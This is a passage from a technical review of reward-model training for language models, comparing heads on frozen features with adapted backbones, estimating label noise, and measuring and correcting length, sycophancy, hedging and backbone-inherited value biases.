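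The models trained on stored vectors were consistently better than the GPT-2 reward model. They also matched or outperformed the adapted Gemma-2B when labels were few or often wrong, and their results varied less between runs. They did about as well as the adapted model on harmlessness in every setting, but the adapted model was better on helpfulness and gained more from additional pairs and cleaner labels.

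Most of the apparent conflict with Yang and colleagues comes from the amount of usable information in the labels. Sun and colleagues stopped at 10,000 pairs, while Yang and colleagues' main results used 40,000 and 400,000. Wrong labels shrink a dataset's useful size further. If errors occur at random, information theory gives the value of one label with error rate e as:

information = 1 + e · log₂(e) + (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

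A label that is wrong 5% of the time carries about 0.71 bits of information, and one that is wrong 40% of the time carries about 0.03. So 10,000 labels with 40% errors carry only about as much information as 400 labels with 5% errors. A backbone with adapters can fit many of the wrong labels individually, while a small head on fixed features has less freedom to do so.

The choice also depends on the test data. Yang and colleagues' frozen head lost to the adapted model on Unified-Feedback even with 8,000 pairs, and won only on a different dataset. A developer who tests only on held-out pairs from the training dataset will therefore tend to favour adaptation earlier than one who expects a distribution shift.

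The source of the labels may explain some of the remaining difference. A reward model is itself a neural network, so its preferences may be easier than people's to imitate with a head on another network's features. Sun and colleagues' results support using frozen features for small or noisy datasets, but they need to be confirmed with human labels.

### Label noise doesn't explain every low score

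Linear heads on frozen backbones often reach only about 60% accuracy on human preference pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports about 58–62% on HH-RLHF, 60–63% on UltraFeedback and 75–80% on Nectar, another preference dataset. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) also reports about 61% on HH-RLHF, with a looped transformer as the backbone. In that experiment, training on difference vectors gave about the same accuracy as labeling each response separately (61.9% and 61.1% for one model).

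The first paper suggests that its heads are close to the limit set by noise in the labels, because annotators on HH-RLHF agree with one another only about 63% of the time. However, agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose two annotators each pick the truly preferred response with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They then agree with probability:

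agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 63% corresponds to a p of about 75%, so a classifier that always picked the truly preferred response would match about 75% of the labels, well above the heads' 62%.

Models with trained backbones come close to that figure. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), eight-billion-parameter models with LoRA adapters scored between 71% and 73% on both the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF when trained on human labels. Some of the studies of heads on frozen backbones used smaller models, so training the backbone may not account for the whole difference. But the labels clearly contain more signal than those heads extracted.

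Preference training can also make useful information easier to extract from the model's hidden states. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* compares a pretrained Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion weights to a version trained on preferences. At most layers, a linear head was more accurate on the preference-trained version's hidden states.

Training the backbone also helps classifiers on a related task. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) tests whether text meets written criteria, such as formatting instructions or safety rules, so its classifiers are not preference models. Its linear heads receive the final token's hidden state from every layer, which is 92,160 numbers for a Qwen3 backbone with four billion weights. A model trained end to end still did better on every benchmark. It could also accept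 a new criterion written as text, while the frozen approach needed a separate head for each criterion.

### The effect depends on the backbone

More recent results show that neither freezing nor a penalty helps reliably under a distribution shift. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained reward models with heads on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, using Llama backbones of two sizes. They compared standard training with frozen features and with the text penalty from GRM:

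| Backbone | Training | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | Standard | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8 billion weights | Frozen features | 66.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| 8 billion weights | Text penalty | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| 3 billion weights | Standard | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3 billion weights | Frozen features | 63.0 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| 3 billion weights | Text penalty | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |

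With the larger backbone, the results for the penalty resemble those of Yang and colleagues. The frozen features were slightly better than standard training on the two other datasets, despite the large number of training pairs. With the smaller backbone, both methods lowered accuracy on every test. The smaller model's original features may have been less useful for judging responses, so preserving them had less value. Differences in training settings could also be responsible, and the results in the table don't distinguish between these explanations.

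Wang and colleagues also tried partial freezing on generative judges, training everything except the embedding table, which turns each token into its first vector. This raised the larger judge's RewardBench score from 80.0 to 82.6 but lowered the smaller one's from 78.8 to 76.8. Both judges lost more than a point on Unified-Feedback. So freezing part of a model isn't always a safe compromise between freezing all of it and training all of it.

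Their own method, GRAM, uses unlabeled data to adapt the backbone. A generative judge first learns to write both responses to a prompt, without being told which one people preferred, and then trains on labeled pairs. On judging summaries, with 5,000 labeled pairs for the final stage, the first stage made a large difference:

| Data for the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
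| 100,000 general response pairs, without any summaries | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general response pairs, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

Unlabeled responses are much easier to collect than preference labels, because a language model can write them. GRAM takes both responses as input together and generates a verdict, so its gains may not fully carry over to a model with a head. Still, GRM's text loss also trains the backbone to predict responses, and its benefit may come from a similar source.

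Training more of the model also didn't help with reward models for images and text. Li and colleagues trained reward models on captions with planted errors and tested them on other benchmarks. On Multimodal RewardBench, full fine-tuning caught up with a linear head only when the backbone had at least eight billion weights. On VL-RewardBench, it did worse than the linear head at 32 billion, although the team stopped that run after 150 of 400 planned steps. Fine-tuning may have adapted the backbone too closely to the planted errors, which differ from the faults in ordinary responses.

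### Penalising drift when the labels are unreliable

Le and colleagues trained a small reward model, the weak teacher, on the original labels for half of a dataset, then used it to label pairs in the other half for a larger reward model. The teacher's mistakes are systematic rather than random, so a larger model can learn them as if they were preferences. This problem also arises when developers use a language model as an annotator.

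The team's method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for moving the hidden states away from those of a frozen copy of the original model:

penalty = average of (trained value − original value)²

The average covers every number in the last layer's hidden states for the response tokens. This restricts the hidden states more directly than GRM's text loss does. The frozen copy is needed only during training, and in one run it increased training time by about 14% without noticeably increasing peak memory.

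In one experiment, a Llama teacher with one billion weights labeled pairs from HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, to train a student with eight billion weights. The table shows accuracy on HelpSteer3 and on two datasets not used in training. It also includes results for simpler ways of limiting how much training could change the student.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
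|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, standard training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, LoRA rank 8 instead of 16 | 75.5% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| Student, early stopping | 76.5% | 56.8% | 70.2% |
| Student, penalty on changes to the weights | 76.7% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| Student, penalty on changes to the hidden states | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Same model, standard training on human labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

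Every restriction improved accuracy on both other datasets. Early stopping and a smaller adapter gave part of the benefit without extra computation, so they are worth trying first. The penalty on hidden states had the best overall balance, and on Anthropic Helpful the student did about as well as a model trained on human labels.

The team also measured how far the hidden states had moved. Most of the change occurred in the middle and final layers, and ANCHOR generally reduced this change. The team tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The smallest gave the highest accuracy, although it didn't keep the hidden states closest to the originals. A strong penalty keeps the features so close to the originals that the model can't learn enough from the labels. Since the best weight was the lowest one tested, an even smaller one might have done better.

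Another test supports the idea that the penalty preserves useful features. The team froze several trained students and fitted a new linear head to each, using human labels from HelpSteer3. The head on the ANCHOR student reached 75.2% on HelpSteer3 and 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 71.1% and 55.1% for the student with standard training. On UltraFeedback, the difference was less than one percentage point.

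The average benefit is much smaller than in the Llama experiment. Across two model families and six datasets, the penalty reduced the gap to a model trained on the target dataset's original labels from 6.4 to 5.5 points. (UltraFeedback's original labels are based on GPT-4's evaluations rather than people's.) Training the student on the source dataset's original labels still left a gap of 5.2 points, so the penalty removed most of the loss caused by weak labels but not the much larger loss caused by moving to a different dataset. It also made several cases worse. For example, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful with the penalty and 59.4% without it.

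### What stored vectors make cheap

A frozen backbone produces the same vector for a response every time, so a developer can store the vector and reuse it in later experiments. In Sun and colleagues' timings, training a small model on stored vectors took seconds, while adapting a backbone with two billion weights took over an hour.

The savings grow when an experiment needs many models. Sun and colleagues trained and evaluated 12,000 small reward models in less than a day on a server with 128 processor cores. Yang and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor to adapt a model with two billion weights to 40,000 pairs, and about 94 hours for one with seven billion.

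Scoring also becomes much faster. Sun and colleagues estimate that a language model with two billion weights takes more than 100 hours to score six million responses on a GPU. With stored vectors, a small model can score a million responses in about a minute. Those vectors contain about two billion numbers, or roughly eight gigabytes at four bytes each. If the developer changes the backbone or the layer, the stored vectors become unusable.

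These savings can be used to build an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. Sun and colleagues averaged ten models that used the same stored vectors and found significant improvements, which were smaller when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. Averaging can cancel mistakes that differ between the heads, but not those that all the heads share because the backbone represents two responses as too similar. An ensemble of separately adapted backbones may correct more of these shared mistakes, but it takes much more compute. When Yang and colleagues averaged three adapted models trained on 400,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment rose from 73.4% to 76.8%, compared with 79.8% for a single model with the text penalty.

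Another use is to represent individual tastes. A single head learns a compromise between annotators, so it can't serve both a reader who wants detail and one who wants brevity. Training a separate reward model for each person would require far more labels than most people would provide.

Luo and colleagues propose a cheaper method in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025). Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Applied to the difference vectors of preference pairs, it gives as many directions as the hidden state has numbers. Each direction w_k then serves as a separate linear head:

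r_k = w_k · h

A person's reward is a weighted combination of these scores, so adapting to someone new requires only finding suitable weights, without training the heads or the backbone further. If someone usually chooses the response that scores higher on one head, that head should get more weight. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first head corresponds to the majority's preference and later ones to other aspects of a response.

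Principal components show how chosen and rejected responses differ, but a large difference isn't necessarily one that people care about. Response length, for example, could produce a strong component because it varies greatly. Luo and colleagues obtained 2,048 or 4,096 heads and didn't examine each one by hand, and they say the last hundred may mostly capture noise. With only a few pairs from a new user, it therefore makes sense to combine a few of the leading heads rather than weight thousands.

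### A rule of choice

The first model to train should nearly always be a head on stored vectors, because it takes seconds and provides a baseline for the more expensive methods. Whether to go further depends mainly on the number of pairs, the reliability of the labels and the available computing power:

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| No graphics processor for training, or a need for many different heads | Head on stored vectors |
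| Fewer than about 10,000 pairs, or about 40% or more of the labels wrong | Head on stored vectors, then adapters with a penalty if the budget allows |
| Tens of thousands of fairly reliable pairs | Adapters, with and without a penalty |
| Hundreds of thousands of reliable pairs | Adapters or full fine-tuning, with and without a penalty |

The boundaries are approximate because they come from a few datasets and from backbones with at most eight billion weights. A larger model may have better original features. The evidence for full fine-tuning over adapters is especially limited, so a measured gain is needed to justify the extra resources it uses.

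A developer can estimate label noise by asking a second annotator to judge a few hundred of the same pairs. Solving the agreement formula for the error rate gives:

error rate = (1 − √(2 · agreement − 1)) / 2

The InstructGPT labelers agreed about 73% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 16%. An agreement of 63% corresponds to about 25%. These estimates assume that annotators make mistakes independently. If they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, they will agree more often and the formula will underestimate the error rate.

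If the classifier will be used on new kinds of prompts or responses, the developer should compare the candidate methods on a second dataset as well as on held-out pairs from the first. A different method can score best on each test, as happened in Yang and colleagues' 8,000-pair experiment.

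## Biases from the backbone and from the training pairs

A reward model can rank responses wrongly because of biases its backbone learned before preference training, or because of flaws in the preference pairs. Better annotation may do little to correct a bias from the backbone, and a new backbone trained on the same flawed pairs may learn the same shortcut again.

To help separate these sources, a developer can train different backbones on the same pairs with the same settings to see which biases depend on the backbone, then keep the backbone and change the pairs to see which depend on the pairs. Both comparisons need repeat runs with different random seeds, because scores vary somewhat even between runs with the same backbone and pairs.

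Li and colleagues made both comparisons with their linear heads on frozen backbones. Using the same pairs, they trained one head on a backbone with two billion weights and another on one with eight billion. They tested both on safety and bias pairs where accuracy mostly reflected how each head treated length. The first head was 99.8% accurate and the second 18.7%, and their scores correlated with length in opposite directions. In quick tests with eight seeds per backbone, accuracy averaged 96.7% and 56.9% and varied little between seeds, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

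For the second comparison, the team kept the smaller backbone and trained one head on the planted caption errors that were easiest for CLIP to detect and another on those that were hardest. CLIP is a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. The results suggest that two heads with similar accuracy on one benchmark can have learned quite different rewards. The heads were almost equally accurate on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, one scored 72.0% at spotting invented details and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

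The length result also shows that these two sources of bias can interact. In about two thirds of the training pairs, both captions had the same length, and in the rest the rejected caption was only about 5% shorter. The pairs therefore contained little evidence about length, so whether longer responses scored higher or lower depended on the backbone's representation. The heads also read different layers, so this comparison changes the layer as well as the backbone. A developer could correct such a bias by adding pairs that give clearer evidence about length or by choosing another representation.

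### Values that come with the backbone

Ordinary preference pairs rarely show whether, for example, freedom matters more than friendship, so a backbone's influence may be easiest to see on questions like this. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten open reward models that rank highly on RewardBench, six with a Llama 3 backbone and four with Gemma 2.

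The study builds on exhaustive token search, which scores every token in the model's vocabulary as a response to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token responses without sampling. In earlier work with this method, several of the same researchers linked over a quarter of the variance in token-rank differences between reward models to the choice of backbone. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

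To measure the difference more precisely, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists compiled and validated. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "capability", while communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In their main analysis, they ranked 263 of these words, not the whole vocabulary, for each model on each of 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

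When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. A tendency to score some words highly regardless of the prompt would not produce this reversal.

The effect was moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. At a d of 0.40, two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread overlap a lot, and a random value from the higher one exceeds a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time.

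Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The results were less consistent for a second word list, which covered five moral themes. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to the positive prompts, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same backbone ranked the words higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing, so the difference is hard to interpret as a preference for those values.

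Public reward models differ in size, training data and training methods as well as in backbone. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama-based models has more than eight billion. The team therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves, before any reward training, by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. The pattern matched that of the reward models in both the chat versions and the versions with only pretraining, so the difference existed before chat or preference training.

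The team also compared the two language models across all the tokens they share. If p is the probability that the Gemma model gives a token and q the probability that the Llama model gives it, then log(q/p) acts as an implicit reward for turning one model into the other, much like the reward in DPO. But this ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. To prevent this, the team weighted it by the average probability:

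score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million. The log ratio is 6.9, but the weighted score is only about 0.000003. If the two models instead give a word probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the log ratio is 0.9 and the weighted score is 0.32.

For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score of all the shared tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. The team repeated the calculation for 21 pairings of chat models, using Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and the gap generally grew with model size. The size difference between the public reward models is therefore unlikely to explain their different rankings.

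### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same pairs and settings for both, to isolate the effect of the backbone. They used the standard Bradley-Terry loss and rank-32 LoRA, and saved each model every 1,000 steps. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference collection. Another set used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback.

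In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved versions. The rankings then stabilised about a third of the way through training, while a gap remained. Preference training moved the models towards each other by raising the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "families".

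The final gap depended on the number of training pairs but little on their source. About 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. That figure comes from one contrast between values and one pair of backbones, with models of only two or three billion weights, so it may not hold in general.

A reward model trained in the same way on a third backbone, Qwen2.5 3B, ranked communion words even more favourably than the Gemma-based one. On the Skywork pairs, the Qwen-based model's difference from the others didn't narrow during training and may have widened. The gap between the Qwen and Llama models remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback.

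The gap also remained in two public GRM models by Yang and colleagues, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, after training on more than 630,000 pairs. GRM includes a loss that helps the backbone keep its ability to predict text, and this loss may also preserve the backbone's values. Christian and colleagues suggest this explanation but say that testing it would take more targeted experiments. Another team trained the GRM models on a different mixture of data, so comparing them with the controlled runs doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. A direct test would be to train each backbone on the same pairs with and without the loss.

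The derivation for linear heads suggests why such a gap can remain even with a lot of training data. Each training pair affects a new response's score only to the extent that their vectors align, so thousands of comparisons between good and bad code may barely change the scores of "Love" and "Freedom". The number of relevant pairs probably matters more than the total, although the experiments didn't vary this directly.

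A gap between two reward models also doesn't show which one is wrong. The study compared the models with each other, not with people's answers to the same prompts. The average human answer might be close to one model's, between the two or outside their range. A developer who wants to correct the bias first needs evidence of what the intended users prefer.

### The limits of one-word tests

Limiting answers to one word makes it possible to test every response, but few people use a reward model this way. Most training responses are much longer, so the model is scoring text unlike most of its training data. Many prompts can't be answered in one word. Vocabularies also differ between backbones, which restricts some comparisons to the tokens they share.

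The rankings also don't show how strongly the bias affects ordinary responses. A Gemma-based model might rank "Love" first and still score an essay about independence above an equally good essay about family. In the earlier work, the researchers searched for high-scoring responses of several short lengths, including two and nine tokens, and found the same qualitative patterns. This is preliminary evidence that the result extends beyond single words, but the strings this kind of search finds aren't typical answers either.

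A more realistic test would use pairs of full responses to the same request for advice. In each pair, one response would emphasise independence and the other relationships, with quality, length and tone kept as similar as possible. Scoring these pairs with reward models built on several backbones would show whether the difference is large enough to change which response scores higher.

### Pairs that give the answer away

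The choice of rejected responses can make a reward model learn the wrong preference even if every label is correct. Li and colleagues tested an inexpensive way to make preference pairs, using a person's caption of an image as the chosen response and a language model's caption of the same image as the rejected one. A head trained on these pairs scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. When used to select among several captions, it picked those that mentioned more objects that weren't in the image.

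The human and machine captions differed in authorship, length and style as well as in accuracy, so the head could separate them without checking them against the image. A score of 36% means the head rated the worse response higher in most of the benchmark's pairs. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from signs of authorship rather than from length or other features of style.

The same problem can arise whenever chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, for example if a strong language model writes all the chosen ones and a weak model writes all the rejected ones. High accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't rule it out, because those pairs contain the same clue. Li and colleagues also trained a head on pairs in which every rejected caption belonged to a different image. It reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the backbone did when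 used as a judge without further training.

Their main method largely avoids these clues by editing a single fact in the chosen caption, so both captions have the same author and style, and usually the same length. For text responses, a developer could take both from the same language model or plant one error in a good answer, although planted errors may differ from real mistakes.

### Five biases in public reward models

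Developers have known about some of these shortcuts for years, and newer datasets try to remove them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether they persist. Four of their five reward models are recent and score between 70% and 89% on RewardBench 2. The fifth, an older model built on DeBERTa, scores 26%. The tests mostly used questions with a known correct answer:

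| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Make the correct solution nearly three times as long and compare it with an incorrect one of normal length | Accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points in the recent models and rose by 34 in the DeBERTa model |
| Overconfidence | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer only | Accuracy fell by 9 to 31 points |
| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the model otherwise ranks correctly | The wrong answer won 24% to 63% of the time |
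| Answer order | List the correct option first or last in the question | Accuracy on mathematics differed by 4 to 37 points |
| Model-specific style | Correlate the score with how typical the text is of a particular language model | Each reward model's strongest correlation was between 0.23 and 0.37 in size |

The DeBERTa model showed the usual bias towards long solutions, but the four recent models penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this penalty to training data curated to remove the preference for length, a correction that may have gone too far.

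The sycophancy test used only questions for which the reward model ranked the correct answer first when the user made no suggestion. Deferring to the user can be sensible when the model would otherwise be wrong, but in this test the user's suggestion changed rankings that had been correct.

To measure style, the team calculated the log probability per byte that each of ten language models gave to a response. It then subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from each model's value, so that text that all the models gave a high probability wouldn't count as one model's style. The correlations between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The strongest was 0.37, which corresponds to about 14% of the variance in the scores' ranks.

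All five reward models, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa, gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. The scores of the model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with its own backbone's style, but 0.17 with the style of Llama 3.1 8B. A preference for their own backbones therefore doesn't fully explain these correlations. A common source in the preference data could explain the pattern, but text to which Qwen2.5-7B assigns high probability may also be better on average, and the correlation can't separate style from quality.

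Three of the models allow a rough version of the two comparisons described at the start. Two come from the same Skywork training pipeline but have different backbones, and two are built on Llama 3.1 8B but come from different developers:

| Measure | Skywork on Qwen3 8B | Skywork on Llama 3.1 8B | AllenAI on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion by the user wins | 24% | 31% | 58% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct solution is long | 14 points | 8 points | 25 points |
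| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 23 points | 27 points | 23 points |
| Difference between correct option first and last, mathematics | 8 points | 24 points | 18 points |

For sycophancy and length, changing the developer made a larger difference than changing the backbone, which suggests that the pairs or training methods matter more. For answer order on mathematics, the two Llama-based models were closer to each other than to the third, which suggests that the backbone has some influence. But this pattern didn't hold on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, where the differences were 10, 0 and 7 points. The loss from hedging was similar in all three models. Neither comparison can reveal a cause shared by all the backbones or all the preference datasets.

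This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the developers also used different training procedures. Someone who finds a serious bias in a public reward model can still use this evidence to decide which kind of replacement to try first.

### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Once a developer knows about a bias, retraining isn't always necessary. Fein and colleagues removed some biases from finished reward models with a short linear calculation. For length, it works as follows:

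1. Collect normal and long versions of the same correct solutions.
2. Run the reward model on all of them and save the last layer's hidden state at the last token.
3. Subtract the average for the normal versions from the average for the long versions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p.
4. For each new response with hidden state h, calculate p · h, which measures how far h extends in that direction.
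5. Subtract that component from h, then apply the original head.

The fifth step uses the formula:

corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component, and α = 0.5 removes half of it. To correct several biases together, the developer first makes their directions perpendicular, because otherwise the calculation would subtract any shared part more than once.

If the head is linear, the same correction can be made once, in the head itself:

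new w = w − α(w · p)p

This gives exactly the same scores, so correcting the head adds no computation when the model scores responses. In the earlier example with weights of 2 for answering the question and 0.5 for length, removing the length direction (0, 1) changes the head to (2, 0). The better but shorter response, which had lost by 0.1, now wins by 0.4.

The table shows how often each model ranked the correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the length correction:

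| Reward model | Normal length: before | Normal length: after | Long: before | Long: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork on Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork on Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork on Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the recent models, but the improvement for the remaining one was small and not statistically significant. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to about chance, which shows that it had been recognising long solutions rather than correct ones.

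The method also nearly eliminated the average loss of accuracy from hedging. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, it reduced the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across answer positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but the standard deviation for Skywork on Llama didn't change.

General accuracy changed little. The average on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction. The team's statistical test only rules out an average loss of five points or more, which is about the spread between the five best models on that benchmark. Individual models can also lose more than the average, as the AllenAI model did when it lost 1.9 points with the length correction.

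The team then used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. For general requests, it calculated a new length direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. Among responses to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model.

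An older method, which adjusts scores using the overall relationship between reward and length, did better across all prompts, where it reduced the correlation between the two from 0.316 to 0.037. But the correlation among responses to the same prompt, which is the one that matters for best-of-N selection, was still 0.116.

### Biases that a single direction doesn't capture

The same calculation failed on sycophancy. The team found a direction that separates agreement with the user from disagreement, but agreement is right when the user is right. Removing the direction reduced both kinds of agreement, often with a larger effect on the useful kind:

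| Reward model and test | Agrees with a wrong suggestion: before | After | Agrees with a correct suggestion: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork on Qwen3 8B, BigBench | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI on Llama 3.1 8B, PlausibleQA | 26.5% | 23.2% | 70.1% | 27.5% |
| AllenAI on Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |

The figures for correct suggestions come from questions that the reward model ranked wrongly without help, where a correct suggestion is most useful. In the last row, the correction made both results worse.

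A separate test helps explain the failure. The team trained linear classifiers on the hidden states to tell harmful from helpful agreement, then measured the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other (0.5 is chance). The results ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling long solutions from normal ones. A linear correction can't reliably remove only harmful agreement if a linear classifier can barely tell it from helpful agreement.

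Fein and colleagues also class model-specific style as resistant, but the evidence for this is less clear. Linear classifiers recognised style moderately well, at 0.66 to 0.85. After the team removed one direction, this fell to about 0.54 in four of the five models, much as it did for answer order, which the team classes as correctable. However, this test measures how well a classifier can detect style in the hidden states, not how much style affects the score.

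### Hand-written features as detectors

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) proposes another approach, called PRISM, which discourages shortcuts during training. It first measures the suspected shortcuts in every response, using hand-written features of the kind that once produced the score itself. Simple rules calculate the response's length and its type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary variety, while GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. The paper also lists sentiment among the features.

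The training loss has two additional terms:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − λ₁K) + λ₂R

K measures how similar the two responses are on the suspected shortcuts. It is 1 if they are identical on all of them and approaches 0 as they become more different. For one feature, K is e^(−d²/ω²), where d is the difference between the responses on that feature and ω sets how quickly K falls as d grows. With several features, K is a weighted average of the values for each feature.

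Subtracting λ₁K shrinks the score gap used in the loss for similar pairs, which gives them more influence on training. This makes sense because a shortcut that both responses share can't explain the annotator's choice. The effect is modest in the paper, where λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. At that value, the influence of a pair with K = 1 and a score gap of 1.0 rises by about 7%.

R penalises correlation between the reward and each suspected shortcut, such as response length. The penalty is the sum of the squared correlations, each computed across a batch of responses. A model that systematically gives longer responses higher scores is therefore penalised even if the preferred responses in the training pairs tend to be longer.

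On RewardBench, PRISM averaged 87.8 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone. A standard reward model with the same backbone and a similar data mixture averaged 84.7, and GRM averaged 87.0. More than half of PRISM's gain over the standard model came from the reasoning category, where answer formatting can reveal the correct choice. The paper gives no error intervals, so the 0.8-point lead over GRM may not be meaningful.

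Results were similar on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests sensitivity to style and small errors. PRISM averaged 71.0, and the best of twelve other models averaged 70.1. At the hardest of the three levels, however, PRISM scored 46.9, and five of the other models scored higher. PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while the standard model's scores were strongly correlated with length.

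A correlation near zero can hide a length bias, because a batch contains responses to different prompts. A reward model can reduce R by lowering all its scores for prompts that tend to get long responses, without changing which response to each prompt scores highest. Measuring the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt would avoid this problem, and the results of Fein and colleagues show that it can differ considerably from the correlation across a batch.

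### When a correction removes real signal

A property can be both a shortcut and a sign of quality. A longer answer may contain padding or an explanation that a shorter one lacks, and an agreeable answer may flatter the user or confirm a correct belief. PRISM, for example, penalises the reward's correlation with a list of features that includes helpfulness, which is usually part of what a reward model should measure. The penalty is small, which may limit the damage, but a developer should have a specific reason to penalise such a feature.

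The direction used in a linear correction can also mix the shortcut with quality. Suppose the long solutions in the example above also answered the question better, so the measured direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing it changes the head from (2, 0.5) to (1.04, −0.78). The weight on answering the question falls by almost half, and the weight on length becomes negative. A response that answers better and is longer than its alternative, with a difference vector of (0.5, 1), scored 1.5 higher before the correction but scores 0.26 lower after it. If the clean direction (0, 1) were removed instead, the response would still score 1.0 higher.

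The correction for hedging stopped the model from rejecting correct answers because of a cautious phrase, but it also weakened a reasonable preference for stating correct answers plainly. When a reward model already ranks the correct answer first, it should score a direct version of that answer above a hedged one. On mathematics, Skywork on Llama did so 100% of the time before the correction and 59.9% afterwards.

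Removing only part of the direction can preserve more of the signal. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which version got the highest score. In a well-calibrated model, high confidence should win more often on questions that the model ranks correctly. The table shows the correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness for different values of α:

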